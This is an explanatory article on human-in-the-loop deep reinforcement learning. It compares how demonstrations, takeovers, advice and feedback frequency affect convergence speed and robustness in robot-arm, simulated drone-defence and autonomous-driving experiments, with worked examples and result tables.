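# Convergence speed and robustness when humans intervene in deep reinforcement learning

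## What intervention, convergence speed and robustness mean

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. On physical machines, trials are slow and some errors cause damage, so engineers often have a person intervene during training by demonstrating the task, taking the controls or stopping a bad move. Convergence speed is how soon the machine reaches a stated success rate. Robustness is how well its performance holds when something differs from training, such as when the person is no longer there to help. Intervention usually shortens training, but it does not necessarily make the machine robust, and many experiments measure only convergence speed.

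### A robot arm learning to close a lid

Take a robot arm that has to close the lid of a bin. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, set this task, along with seven others, for a learning system they call SiLRI, so the example comes with real settings. At every time step the arm receives a state: images from two cameras plus the position and orientation of its gripper. It answers with an action, a small movement or rotation of the gripper. Then it receives a reward, which is 10 when the lid shuts and −0.05 at every other step. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, here a neural network. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the approach for tasks where the goal is obvious and the way to reach it is not, and a lid fits that well enough. Training looks for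 the policy with the largest expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where r is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A second network, the critic, estimates the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is how much discounted reward will follow action a in state s. Each update pulls Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there, so the critic learns Q-values backwards from the goal. If γ is 0.98 and the action that shuts the lid is worth 10, the action one step earlier is worth −0.05 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.75, and the one before that about 9.5. The policy network then shifts towards actions with higher Q-values.

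None of this starts until the lid has shut at least once. A learner finds its first success by chance through exploration, or trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. SiLRI explores by adding a little random noise to each action. But an untrained arm can move for hours without touching the lid, and every one of those steps earns the same reward of −0.05, so the critic has almost no basis for telling good steps from bad ones. A person who closes the lid a few times adds the missing rewards of 10 to the data.

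Whether the learner can use those 10s depends on the algorithm. An on-policy method learns only from actions that its current policy produced, and discards them once the policy has changed. An off-policy method can also learn from actions chosen by an older policy or a person, because the critic's update has the same form regardless of where the action came from. It keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, HIL-SERL, that uses two buffers, one for human data and one for what happens during training, and draws half of every batch from each. If the human buffer holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 38,000, the learner revisits each human step nineteen times as often as each step in the other buffer. This is a large part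 of how 20 or 30 demonstrations can influence hours of training.

### What a person can contribute, and what data it leaves

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) sorts human input into demonstration, intervention and evaluation. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), adds advice about actions and the option to disallow some of them. For the lid, these make five forms of input.

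| Form | What the person does | What the learner's data gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Closes the lid from start to finish by remote control | A whole run of states, actions and rewards, normally ending in success |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls when the gripper heads past the lid, then hands them back | Human actions in states that the learner's own mistakes produced, and the moment at which the person had seen enough |
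| Blocking | Stops a move that would bend the hinge | A state and a refused action, with no sight of what the action would have caused |
| Advice | Supplies an action or a reward for some share of training; a program can stand in for the person | A suggestion that may be right or wrong |
| Reward feedback | Marks the arm's own behaviour as good or bad | A score for the learner's action, and no better action to copy |

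Takeovers and blocking are both interventions because the person replaces or stops the learner's action. The actions a person takes during a takeover are corrections. According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), corrections take less human effort than demonstrations because the robot arm does most of the task itself and the person concentrates on the difficult states where it tends to fail.

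A takeover provides information beyond the correction itself. HIL-SERL copies the correction into both buffers and puts the arm's own steps only into the second. Some later systems also use the steps just before the takeover, on the assumption that something about them was wrong. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes up to ten of the arm's actions before each intervention and trains the critic to rank them below a reference action learned from successful human runs. A blocked action provides less information, showing only that someone objected unless the system adds a penalty or a substitute action.

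### Copying alone: behaviour cloning and HG-DAgger

A learner can also ignore reward and copy a person. Behaviour cloning collects pairs of states and human actions and trains the policy, by supervised learning, to output the human action in each state. It is simple and quick, but errors compound. If the person always brought the gripper straight down onto the lid, the data contain no state in which the gripper sits three centimetres to the left. A small error takes the policy to such a state, where it has no example to follow, so the next error is bigger.

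An older remedy called DAgger mixes the person and the policy while collecting data. At every step a weighted coin toss decides whose action the machine executes, and the person supplies the right action throughout. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this spoils the data when the expert is human: control flickers back and forth, the controls seem to lag, and people overcorrect. In their version (HG stands for human-gated) the person decides. The policy starts from behaviour cloning and drives until the person judges the state unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Writing g = 1 for the steps under human control, o for what the policy observes and π_H for the person's choice, the data from round i are

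$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1\},$$

so only the recovery actions enter. After each round the policy retrains on everything collected so far.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between parked vehicles. Plain cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger each started with 10,000 cloned actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions or road departures, while DAgger had one of each and plain cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues consider the real-car data too limited to be statistically meaningful.

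They also used the takeovers to build a warning signal. Their policy was an ensemble of networks, and they measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the final policy collided about twelve times as often per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as when it started below it.

HG-DAgger requires a person to spot danger and react in time, which rules out fast processes. It also uses no reward, so training cannot reveal that a person's way of closing the lid is slow or clumsy. Many systems that combine people with reinforcement learning fall between HG-DAgger and pure reward-seeking, with an imitation weight that sets how strongly the policy must stick to human actions.

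### Three units of speed

Convergence speed can be measured in at least three units: environment steps, clock time and hours of human work. An environment step is one cycle of state, action and reward, often a tenth of a second on a robot arm. In an invented example, the lid-closing arm runs at ten steps a second and reaches 90% success with either of two methods. Method A needs an hour of demonstrations and then an hour-long session, resets included, with a person watching throughout. Method B needs ten minutes of demonstrations and a four-hour session, mostly unattended, in which the arm stops and calls someone when it is stuck.

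| To reach 90% success | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 18,000 | 72,000 |
| Clock time, demonstrations included | 2 h | 4 h 10 min |
| Human work | 2 h | 40 min |
| Of which at the controls during training | 9 min | 6 min |

A needs a quarter as many steps as B and about half the clock time, but three times as much human work. A laboratory with one robot and many students might pick A, while a factory would probably pick B.

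Real figures differ just as much. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), eight million steps of a simulated running robot took about three and a half hours of computing, and would have taken a physical robot about 111 hours. "Step" is also ambiguous, because some papers count updates of the network instead. HG-DAgger looks fast on that count, since each update is one simple regression. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that a comparable reinforcement-learning update takes roughly ten times as much computation. In that paper, HG-DAgger completed more updates in the same clock time but did not achieve higher success.

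Papers also measure clock time differently, so comparing their reported times is a poor way to rank methods. The hours in the HIL-SERL results include scripted motions, intended stops and computation. The "active training time" in the ReF-HIL results excludes pretraining. *Mulligan* (2026) counts only recorded robot motion, and on a cable-routing task the session lasted about three times as long as the recordings.

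Researchers often measure human work poorly. They commonly use the intervention ratio, the share of time steps in which the person is in control. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) also counts only takeover steps, which it converts into minutes. But someone who watches for an hour and steers for nine minutes of it has worked for an hour. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), which used the percentage of intervention, acknowledges that the measure is simplistic and that its system still required constant monitoring. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, lists fatigue from such monitoring among the limits on how long this training can run. Time spent recording demonstrations should count too. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), recording 200 demonstrations took about two working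 days, while some eleven hours of data generation and training ran unattended. A fairer measure would divide successes by human time, as *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) does with its "return on human effort".

### Speed, final performance and stability

Final performance is the success rate at which a policy settles, under its training conditions and without help. A policy can learn quickly and still settle at a low success rate. When Luo, Wang and colleagues had a robot arm push a T-shaped block into place, HG-DAgger and ReF-HIL both learned quickly, but the final HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials and the final ReF-HIL policy in all of them. Speed, final performance and the need for intervention can also improve together, though one method's results don't show that they always do. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that,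 compared with its baseline, its method raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5%, cut training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes, and lowered the intervention ratio from 47.1% to 32.3%.

Stability means low variation between training runs and no late drop in performance within a run. Variation between runs can only be measured by repeating the training, which people seldom do on physical robots. For example, Luo and colleagues state that the error margins in the ReF-HIL results describe batches of test episodes with one trained policy.

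Instability also distorts measurements of convergence speed. Training curves commonly show a moving average over 20 episodes, so 90% means 18 successes. A policy whose true success rate is 80% has about a one-in-five chance of 18 or more successes in any given window, and a long run contains many windows. "Time to first reach 90%" therefore makes methods look slightly faster than they are, especially erratic ones. Requiring the policy to stay above 90% would be safer.

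### Four kinds of robustness

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez collect definitions of robust reinforcement learning and find most of them concerned with disturbances, modelling errors and uncertain dynamics. The mathematical version replaces a single model of the world with a set of possible ones, 𝒫, and asks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

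For the lid, 𝒫 might contain every hinge from loose to nearly rusted. Disturbances and changed conditions both fit under this heading. Training with a person in the loop adds the person's mistakes and the person's departure. A method can handle one of these four well and another badly.

A **disturbance** is something that upsets the situation while the policy is acting. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by moving the bin as the gripper approached the lid, to five different poses with three trials each, and comparing success with undisturbed trials. They found that a high score without the disturbance did not guarantee recovery from it. If nobody moved the bin during training, the training curve doesn't measure this recovery, because the training episodes don't include the states that follow such a move.

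**Changed conditions** differ from those in training but stay fixed from the first step to the last, such as a different bin, dimmer light or a stiffer hinge. The test is to freeze the policy, run it under a list of conditions outside the training range, and report the worst result as well as the average. Randomising conditions in training, as many laboratories do with starting positions, widens the range a policy is trained on, but the learning curve still averages over that range and doesn't measure performance outside it.

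**Robustness to human error** is a property of the training method more than of any one policy, so testing it requires training from scratch several times, with operators of different skill or with deliberate mistakes, and comparing the finished policies. Zhao and colleagues used two operators, one of whom needed 99 steps on average to push the T-shaped block into place and the other 125. A single training curve covers one operator on one occasion, so it cannot show how training would have gone with a worse operator. Human error is not rare. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots, and the human action was better than the robot action it replaced in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by near-optimal Q-values.

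Robustness to the **absence of the human** means that the policy still works when nobody is there to correct its mistakes. The test is to run the trained policy unaided, from the same range of starting positions, and count its failures, including the kinds a supervisor used to prevent. If the supervisor always stepped in before a lid jammed, the training data contain no jammed lids, and the policy may not have learned to handle one. The training curve doesn't measure this kind of robustness, because it comes from episodes in which a person could intervene.

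### Why assisted success overstates the policy

Suppose that in 100 recent episodes the person did not intervene in 40, and the arm closed the lid in 36 of those. In the other 60 the person stepped in, and the lid closed every time. Counting every closed lid gives a success rate of 96%. Counting only unaided successes, as Zhao and colleagues do, gives 36%. The policy's own success rate lies between the two. It is 36% if every episode with an intervention would otherwise have failed, and 96% if none of the interventions were needed. The 90% success rate in the 40 untouched episodes is not a reliable estimate either, because the person left the arm alone when things were going well.

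Counting assisted successes overstates a policy's performance, most of all for the method that receives the most help. Luo and colleagues note this about their own HG-DAgger comparison, where interventions were frequent and often led to success, so the policy was probably worse than its curve suggests. Repeated long takeovers that finish the task similarly lead the critic to overestimate values, particularly early in training, so Luo and colleagues advise against them.

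A falling intervention ratio is better evidence, but it depends on when the operator chooses to step in. With the same policy, a patient operator produces a lower ratio than a nervous one. A separate test without intervention avoids this problem. HIL-SERL's evaluations used 100 trials for most tasks, and ReF-HIL's used 60. Even a policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, which is tolerable for handling a bin lid but much less so for driving a car.

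## How much advice to give: simulated drone defence and robot arms

Advice takes up a person's time, and a learner that gets too much of it may perform poorly without it. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the share of advice in a simulated drone battle and concluded that it should be neither too large nor too small. This conclusion is probably right, although their experiment supports only part of it. Work on robot arms suggests that the best amount also changes during training.

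### The drone task and its two buffers

Enemy drones fly towards a restricted area with a radius of 100 metres, and ally drones have to disable them before any get in. An ally must come within 10 metres of an enemy to disable it. The ally's sensors miss a target in range 5% of the time and report positions with some error.

The control system has three layers. At the top, a human supervisor can override the other two. In the middle, a fixed rule sends each ally drone after the closest enemy. Only the bottom layer uses reinforcement learning. Its policy receives the assigned enemy's position relative to the drone and outputs a direction and a speed. Since the policy handles one ally-enemy pair at a time, the same network can control any number of ally drones.

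Advice enters at two points. While collecting data, a drone mostly follows its policy but explores with probability ε, which shrinks over training. When it explores, it takes the adviser's action with probability φ and otherwise adds random noise to its own action. The adviser therefore chooses the action in a fraction φε of the steps. The results of advised steps go into a human buffer, and all others go into an AI buffer.

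Training also has a setting for advice, an "advice probability" that sets how often a sample comes from the human buffer. This probability need not match the share of collected steps that include human advice, so the learner can revisit advised steps far more often than its own, as in HIL-SERL.

The policy network learns from these samples by minimising a mixed loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large actions, it is

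$$L = \beta\,\big[-Q(x, g(x))\big] + (1-\beta)\,\|g(x) - u\|^2,$$

averaged over the batch, where x is the state, g(x) the policy's action and u the stored action. The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second penalises any distance from the stored action, so 1 − β is the imitation weight. With β = 1 the learner only seeks reward, and with β = 0 it only copies. (The published formula has u inside Q as well. This looks like a slip, because the term would then not depend on the policy and could teach it nothing.)

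For the drones, Arabneydi and colleagues describe something closer to a switch, with behaviour cloning where there is advice and ordinary learning from the critic where there is none. If that reading is right, the share of advice in the batch has much the same effect as the imitation weight.

### What 10%, 20% and 100% advice did

Each training run lasted 1,000 trials. A trial began from a random arrangement of drones and usually took a few hundred time steps. Arabneydi and colleagues saved the policy every ten trials, repeated the training ten times, and tested the saved policies in various environments. They measured the success rate, the share of trials that the ally side won.

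Policies that received advice 10% of the time, at random moments, learned in fewer trials and won more often than policies without advice. With 20%, they did better still, and the results varied less. Arabneydi and colleagues think advice points the network's updates in a useful direction, so fewer runs get stuck in a poor solution. At 100%, which is pure imitation, the learner had no chance to explore. The outcome depended heavily on the training arrangements and the particular advice, and the policies did poorly on the test arrangements.

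A modest share of advice improved speed (counted in trials), final performance and stability, while full imitation failed to carry over to new arrangements. But there are no results between 20% and 100%, so the best share could be 25% or 80%. The results also appear mainly as curves, which makes the size of the gains hard to judge. And the 100% condition removes both the learner's own experience and its use of reward, so we can't tell which of the two caused the failure.

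A bigger limitation is that all the advice during training came from programs rather than people. One was a hand-written algorithm, and the other was an agent that had already learned the task. A program can give advice on a random 10% of steps without processing the rest, but a person would have to watch the whole battle to do the same.

### The decoy attack

Arabneydi and colleagues also tested the trained system in two harder battles. In one, 50 ally drones faced 100 enemies, and a policy trained with 20% advice stopped the attack. In the other, five allies faced three enemies, two of which flew closest to the restricted area as decoys while the third was the real threat. The decoys fooled the trained system, but the ally drones stopped the same kind of attack when a human operator helped them.

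The learned policy may not have caused the failure. The middle layer assigns drones to the closest enemy by a fixed rule, which a decoy exploits. The policy at the bottom receives only the position of its assigned enemy, so more advice during its training would hardly have helped. The operator chose a better target live, in a situation that the designers' rule did not cover. The trained system was not robust to the operator's absence here. The published evidence is one example of flight paths for each case, with no count of how often the operator would succeed.

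### An earlier drone study with eleven people

A team with some of the same members had already tried something similar with human participants. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) simulated five drones defending an airport against a single intruder. Eleven people, most of them new to drones, first flew all five drones themselves. Later they supervised drones that already had a trained policy and corrected them when necessary. The team kept 500 winning episodes from each stage.

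New learners then trained from scratch with one of these sets in a separate buffer that supplied 30% of every batch. An extra loss term pushed the Q-value of the demonstrated action above those of the other actions. Humans did not help during the evaluation episodes.

In the harder of two scenarios, learners with the corrected episodes passed 80% success within 1,000 training episodes. Learners without human data took 5,000 or more (another passage in the paper gives 3,500) and ended up about 10% lower. Full human demonstrations also sped up learning, but 500 episodes recorded from a trained agent helped at least as much.

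The figure of 1,000 episodes overstates the benefit of the corrections, though, because it leaves out the episodes already used to train the policy that the participants were correcting.

Islam and colleagues also varied the share of demonstrations in each batch, using recordings from a trained agent in the easier scenario. Learning did not differ significantly between shares of 30%, 50% and 70%, but it did improve when the stock of demonstrations grew from 2,500 episodes to 5,000, and then to 10,000. They guess that variety matters more than share. The corrected episodes were the most varied, covering 2,761 more distinct positions than the human demonstrations and 4,116 more than the agent's. This makes sense, since corrections start from the policy's own mistakes. The shares of 30% to 70% also fall in the gap left by Arabneydi and colleagues. If the two algorithms are comparable, which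 is quite uncertain, performance may vary little across this middle range.

Participants also rated correcting as less mentally demanding, less hurried and less frustrating than flying everything themselves. But everyone did the corrections second, so practice may explain part of the difference. At 30 to 40 minutes per participant, the corrections took roughly five and a half to seven and a half hours of human work in total.

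### Why the best imitation weight changes: a worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. In some state the best action is 1.0. The person always chooses 0.6, which is decent but too timid. The critic's estimate of the best action is right on average, with an error of standard deviation s. Call this estimate c, and suppose that the critic's rating of an action a falls with the square of its distance from c. The mixed loss is then

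$$\beta\,(a - c)^2 + (1-\beta)\,(a - 0.6)^2,$$

and the action that minimises it is a = βc + 0.6(1 − β), a weighted average of the two opinions. Its mean squared error, measured from the best action, is

$$\beta^2 s^2 + 0.16\,(1-\beta)^2,$$

where 0.16 is the square of the person's error of 0.4. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$\beta^* = \frac{0.16}{s^2 + 0.16}.$$

| Critic's error s | Squared error, copying only | Squared error, critic only | Best β | Squared error at the best β |
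|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.138 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.0094 |

The weight given to human advice should fall as the critic improves. Early in training the critic is poor, so the learner should mostly copy the person. Once the critic's typical error has dropped to 0.1, the person's advice should get only 6% of the weight. If the designer keeps the early setting of β = 0.14, the policy settles near 0.66, with a squared error about thirteen times as large as necessary. At 100% imitation, the policy ends at 0.6 no matter how long it trains.

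This arithmetic simplifies real training. Nobody knows s during a run. Human corrections vary, and some are clearly wrong, which raises the 0.16. The critic's error also differs between states, so a weight that varies by state should work better than any fixed one. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a varying weight reached 100% success on a robot task, compared with 76% for a fixed weight.

The example also treats s as given, but s depends on the data. A critic trained only on the person's actions has little basis for rating other actions, so full advice can keep s high and make copying look necessary. The example has only one state, so it doesn't cover the poor results on new arrangements, which are probably due more to the compounding errors of behaviour cloning.

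### Feedback frequency on five robot arms

Some earlier researchers had found that more feedback from a teacher was always better, while others had found that a medium amount was best. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the effect of feedback frequency in interactive reinforcement learning*, suspected that the best frequency depended on the difficulty of the task and on how far training had got. They simulated an arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, with two or four joints in use, and the industrial KUKA arm, with two, four or seven. Each arm had to learn to reach arbitrary target zones, and received a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise.

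The teacher was a program that checked whether the last move had taken the hand further from the target. If so, the arm undid the move and tried another. Feedback was available on a fixed share of steps, from 0 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, plus 0.99. A share of 1 could trap an arm that must first move away from its target to reach it. For each of the 55 combinations of arm and feedback share, Harnack and colleagues trained 20 agents from different random starting points. They tested the agents without feedback, so the results also reflect robustness to the teacher's absence.

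The table gives changes in failure rate, in percentage points, compared with agents trained without feedback. Negative numbers are improvements. "Early" means when the fastest group reached a set failure rate: 5% for the two-joint NAO, 25% for the four-joint NAO, 40% for the two-joint KUKA and 50% for the other two.

| Arm | Best frequency early | Frequency 0.99 early | Best frequency over the whole run | Frequency 0.99 over the whole run |
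|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | 0.5 (−9.9) | −6.2 | 0.7 to 0.99 (−4.2) | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | 0.9 (−48.4) | −40.4 | None significantly better than 0 | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | 0.2 (−5.9) | +7.4 | 0.3 (−5.2) | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 0.6 (−28.6) | +22.7 | None significantly better than 0 | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | 0.2 (−32.0) | +21.4 | 0.5 (−6.9) | −1.8 |

No single frequency was best throughout. Near-constant feedback gave the four-joint NAO a very large early advantage but a slightly worse final policy. On the seven-joint KUKA, when the fastest group reached a 10% failure rate, arms with feedback at 0.99 were failing 81 percentage points more often than arms that had never had a teacher, but by the end the arms with feedback were slightly ahead. Stopping either experiment early would have led to the wrong conclusion about final performance. Across all five cases, no frequency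 of 0.5 or below did significant harm at any stage, so a moderate amount of feedback is a fairly safe choice when testing a range of frequencies isn't practical.

Frequent feedback also made learning more stable. On three of the arms (both two-joint arms and the seven-joint KUKA), agents with little feedback reached a low failure rate and then got worse, temporarily or permanently, while agents with frequent feedback did not. The set-up may explain part of this, because Harnack and colleagues tuned the learning settings on short runs without feedback and used them throughout.

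Imitation can't explain why too much feedback harmed these arms, because the teacher never supplied an action or added any reward. Harnack and colleagues think the teacher makes the task too easy. An arm that must undo nearly every bad move seldom experiences the consequences.

They measured how much easier each feedback frequency made the task by comparing the failure rates of untrained arms with and without feedback. The frequencies that worked best early on reduced the failure rate to roughly 78% to 95% of its unaided level. Frequencies that reduced it further tended to do harm. This check takes little compute because it needs no training, but they derived the range from the same five arms and didn't test it on a new task.

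Finally, they tried changing the feedback frequency during training. The two-joint KUKA arm began with no feedback, then moved to a frequency of 0.5 at the fourteenth pass through the training set and 0.99 at the eighteenth. Performance dipped briefly after a switch, but over the whole run this schedule beat the fixed frequencies. The result comes from only one arm, and they chose when to switch after seeing how the fixed frequencies performed.

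The schedule raises human input over time, while the worked example lowers it. The two are compatible because they involve different kinds of input. An imitation weight ties the policy to the person's level of skill, which holds the learner back once it is better than the person. The teacher for the robot arms only vetoed bad moves, using a distance check that is as accurate at the end of training as at the start. The worked example is more relevant to a human adviser who suggests actions.

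### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly vary how long the advice lasts or how much weight it gets. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must rock back and forth to gain momentum. Each push slightly reduces the reward, so a learner without help settles for standing still. The adviser was a set of rules written by a language model. In the main experiment, it guided the car from step 50,000 to step 53,000, and high rewards followed immediately.

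They then varied the start of the guidance between 5,000 and 40,000 steps and its length between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Starting earlier worked better, and a medium length worked best. A very short period gave too few good examples relative to the learner's own data. A very long one kept a competent learner from finding better routes.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a guided learner still converges to the best policy, provided that the learner and adviser together do at least as well in every state as the learner alone. In the worked example, the person's 0.6 is worth following only while the policy's own choice is more than 0.4 away from the best action. The proof assumes exact updates, which neural networks only approximate, and it relies on someone noticing when the adviser has become worse than the learner.

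Liu's experiments with a real robot arm showed the same thing. A program steered the arm back whenever it strayed too far from a single recorded demonstration. When the program stayed active throughout training on a drawer-opening task, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Results were better when the program was switched off permanently after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions. Raising that limit to 50 switched the program off sooner and gave worse results than the limit of ten.

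How far the arm could stray from the demonstration also mattered. On a plug-insertion task, a tolerance of 2 centimetres worked better than 0.5 centimetres, which left the arm little room to explore, or 4 centimetres, which gave it too little help. A policy from that task needed 54 steps where its demonstration had taken 99, so letting the arm depart from the demonstration could make it faster.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight of a reward based on human brain signals. They recorded the brain activity of 12 people watching a robot, estimated how likely it was that the observer had perceived an error, and turned this estimate into a bonus or penalty for a simulated seven-joint arm. The success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at 0.5. The 0.5 weight also had the lowest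 average number of collisions, 1.86 against 2.54 without the signal, perhaps because the arm became too cautious to succeed often. The spread in all these figures is larger than the differences between them, so the rise and fall in success is suggestive at best.

More human data does not always lower performance. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) keeps a trained policy frozen and uses records of interventions to steer it while it works, so it involves no reinforcement learning. Average success over four tasks rose from 69% with no intervention episodes to 78.5% with ten and 90.5% with fifty, though each additional ten added less than the previous ten. Islam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added more demonstrations. The declines come from help that continues too long or is weighted too heavily, and collecting more examples does not by itself cause either problem.

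None of these newer experiments varied how often a person gave advice during training. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) fixes the frequency at 0.5 for both of its simulated advisers as a reference setting, on the grounds that how often people give advice varies between tasks.

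## Driver takeovers in simulated driving and on mobile robots

A driver who supervises a learning car takes the wheel when the car is about to do something wrong, rather than giving advice on a random 10% of steps. Hug-DRL (2021) and PVP (2023) train simulated cars this way, and both learned much faster than the same algorithm without a driver. iDDQN (2025) instead brings the driver in at regular intervals. For all three, there is less evidence about performance on new roads. In the Hug-DRL experiments, two other methods that used drivers did worse on new roads than training without a driver.

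### Hug-DRL: how control passes to the driver and back

*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning). *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported revised results. The simulated car has to overtake three vehicles on a two-lane road that pedestrians sometimes cross. The policy receives a coarse image that labels each pixel by object type, and it controls only the steering. The reward falls when the car nears the road edge or the vehicle ahead, when it steers jerkily, and when it crashes, which also ends the episode.

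The driver sits at a real steering wheel, and control passes back and forth like this:

1. At each time step the policy chooses a steering angle and adds a little noise for exploration.
2. If the driver has turned the wheel by more than five degrees, the driver's angle replaces the policy's completely.
3. The car carries out the action. The replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state, plus a flag I that is 1 if the action was human.
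4. Once the wheel has stayed still for 0.2 seconds, the policy gets control back.

This rule suits quick swerves better than long bends, in which a driver may hold the wheel still on purpose.

The critic learns as usual, with the human action in place of the policy's. The policy's loss gets an extra term:

$$L = -Q(s, \mu(s)) + I\,\omega\,(a - \mu(s))^2,$$

where μ(s) is the policy's action and a is the stored one. On human steps the second term pulls the policy towards the driver's action, with ω as the imitation weight. Leaving aside how the formula pools the stored steps, the weight is

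$$\omega = \lambda^k\Big[\max\big(e^{\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu(s))},\,1\big) - 1\Big],$$

where k is the number of the episode and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic rates the driver's action one point above the policy's, the bracket equals 1.72. If it rates the driver's action equal or worse, the bracket is zero and the policy ignores the driver. The factor λ^k shrinks the weight as training goes on. If λ were 0.99, only 5% of the weight would remain after 300 episodes.

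The worked example in the previous section supported a similar approach, in which the imitation weight falls as the critic improves. But Hug-DRL uses the critic to rate the driver's actions from the start of training, when the critic is least accurate. An untrained critic can rate a good correction below the policy's own mistake, and the policy then learns nothing directly from that correction.

Wu and colleagues compared Hug-DRL with two simpler methods. HI-RL lets the driver take over but does not change the policy's loss, so only the critic learns from the human actions. IA-RL adds a fixed-weight imitation term to that loss. Both penalise the learner whenever the driver takes over, an approach covered in a later section.

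With HI-RL, the policy may return to a worse action once the driver leaves, even if the driver has shown it a better one. Suppose the policy steers slightly right around an obstacle, and the driver shows that a hard left is much better. The critic learns that a hard left has a high value, but the policy improves by small changes to its own action. If a slight left means hitting the obstacle, the policy keeps steering right.

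Fifteen participants tested this on a car that had already finished its basic training. They could correct it for ten episodes, and it then drove alone for 20. While the drivers helped, the three methods had almost the same average reward, between 1.02 and 1.06. Once the car drove alone, the average was 0.92 for Hug-DRL, 0.76 for IA-RL and 0.19 for HI-RL. This directly tests robustness to the human's absence, and the assisted rewards did not reveal these differences. The results varied a lot between runs, so the gap between Hug-DRL and IA-RL is uncertain.

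### How much faster Hug-DRL learned

Forty people aged 21 to 34 took part in the experiments. For the main comparison, ten licensed drivers practised for 30 minutes and then trained a car with each of the three methods, without knowing which method they were using. Each training run lasted 500 episodes. Wu and colleagues also trained TD3, the off-policy algorithm that Hug-DRL builds on, ten times without a driver. All the policies had some supervised training beforehand.

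Hug-DRL matched IA-RL's final average reward after 171 episodes. The published percentages imply that it matched the unaided learner's final reward after about 133 episodes, nearly four times as fast as the unaided learner.

Counting in episodes overstates Hug-DRL's advantage, though, because a car that crashes early has short episodes. Episodes lasted 93.1 steps on average with Hug-DRL and 44.3 steps without a driver. At those averages, 133 Hug-DRL episodes contain about 12,400 environment steps and 500 unaided episodes contain about 22,200, so the advantage in steps is less than a factor of two. The training rewards also include episodes in which the driver was helping, so they overstate the policy's performance for the reasons given in the first section.

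HI-RL had a lower average reward and longer episodes than IA-RL in the 2021 preprint, but a higher average reward and shorter episodes in the 2023 journal version. Hug-DRL led on both measures in both versions, so its first place is more certain.

### Continuous or intermittent guidance

Because watching 500 episodes is tiring, the drivers in the main comparison took part in only 30 of every 100, with the monitors switched off for the rest. The same ten people later trained another car with Hug-DRL while watching throughout.

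| | Intermittent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes watched | 150 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Intervention ratio | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Average reward without the driver's help | −0.42 | −0.26 |

Reward rose earlier with continuous guidance than with intermittent guidance, but the final rewards were about the same. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two modes, and the drivers reported a lower workload with intermittent guidance. If these results hold up, intermittent guidance is a good choice because it cuts the time spent watching by 70% and produces a similar final policy.

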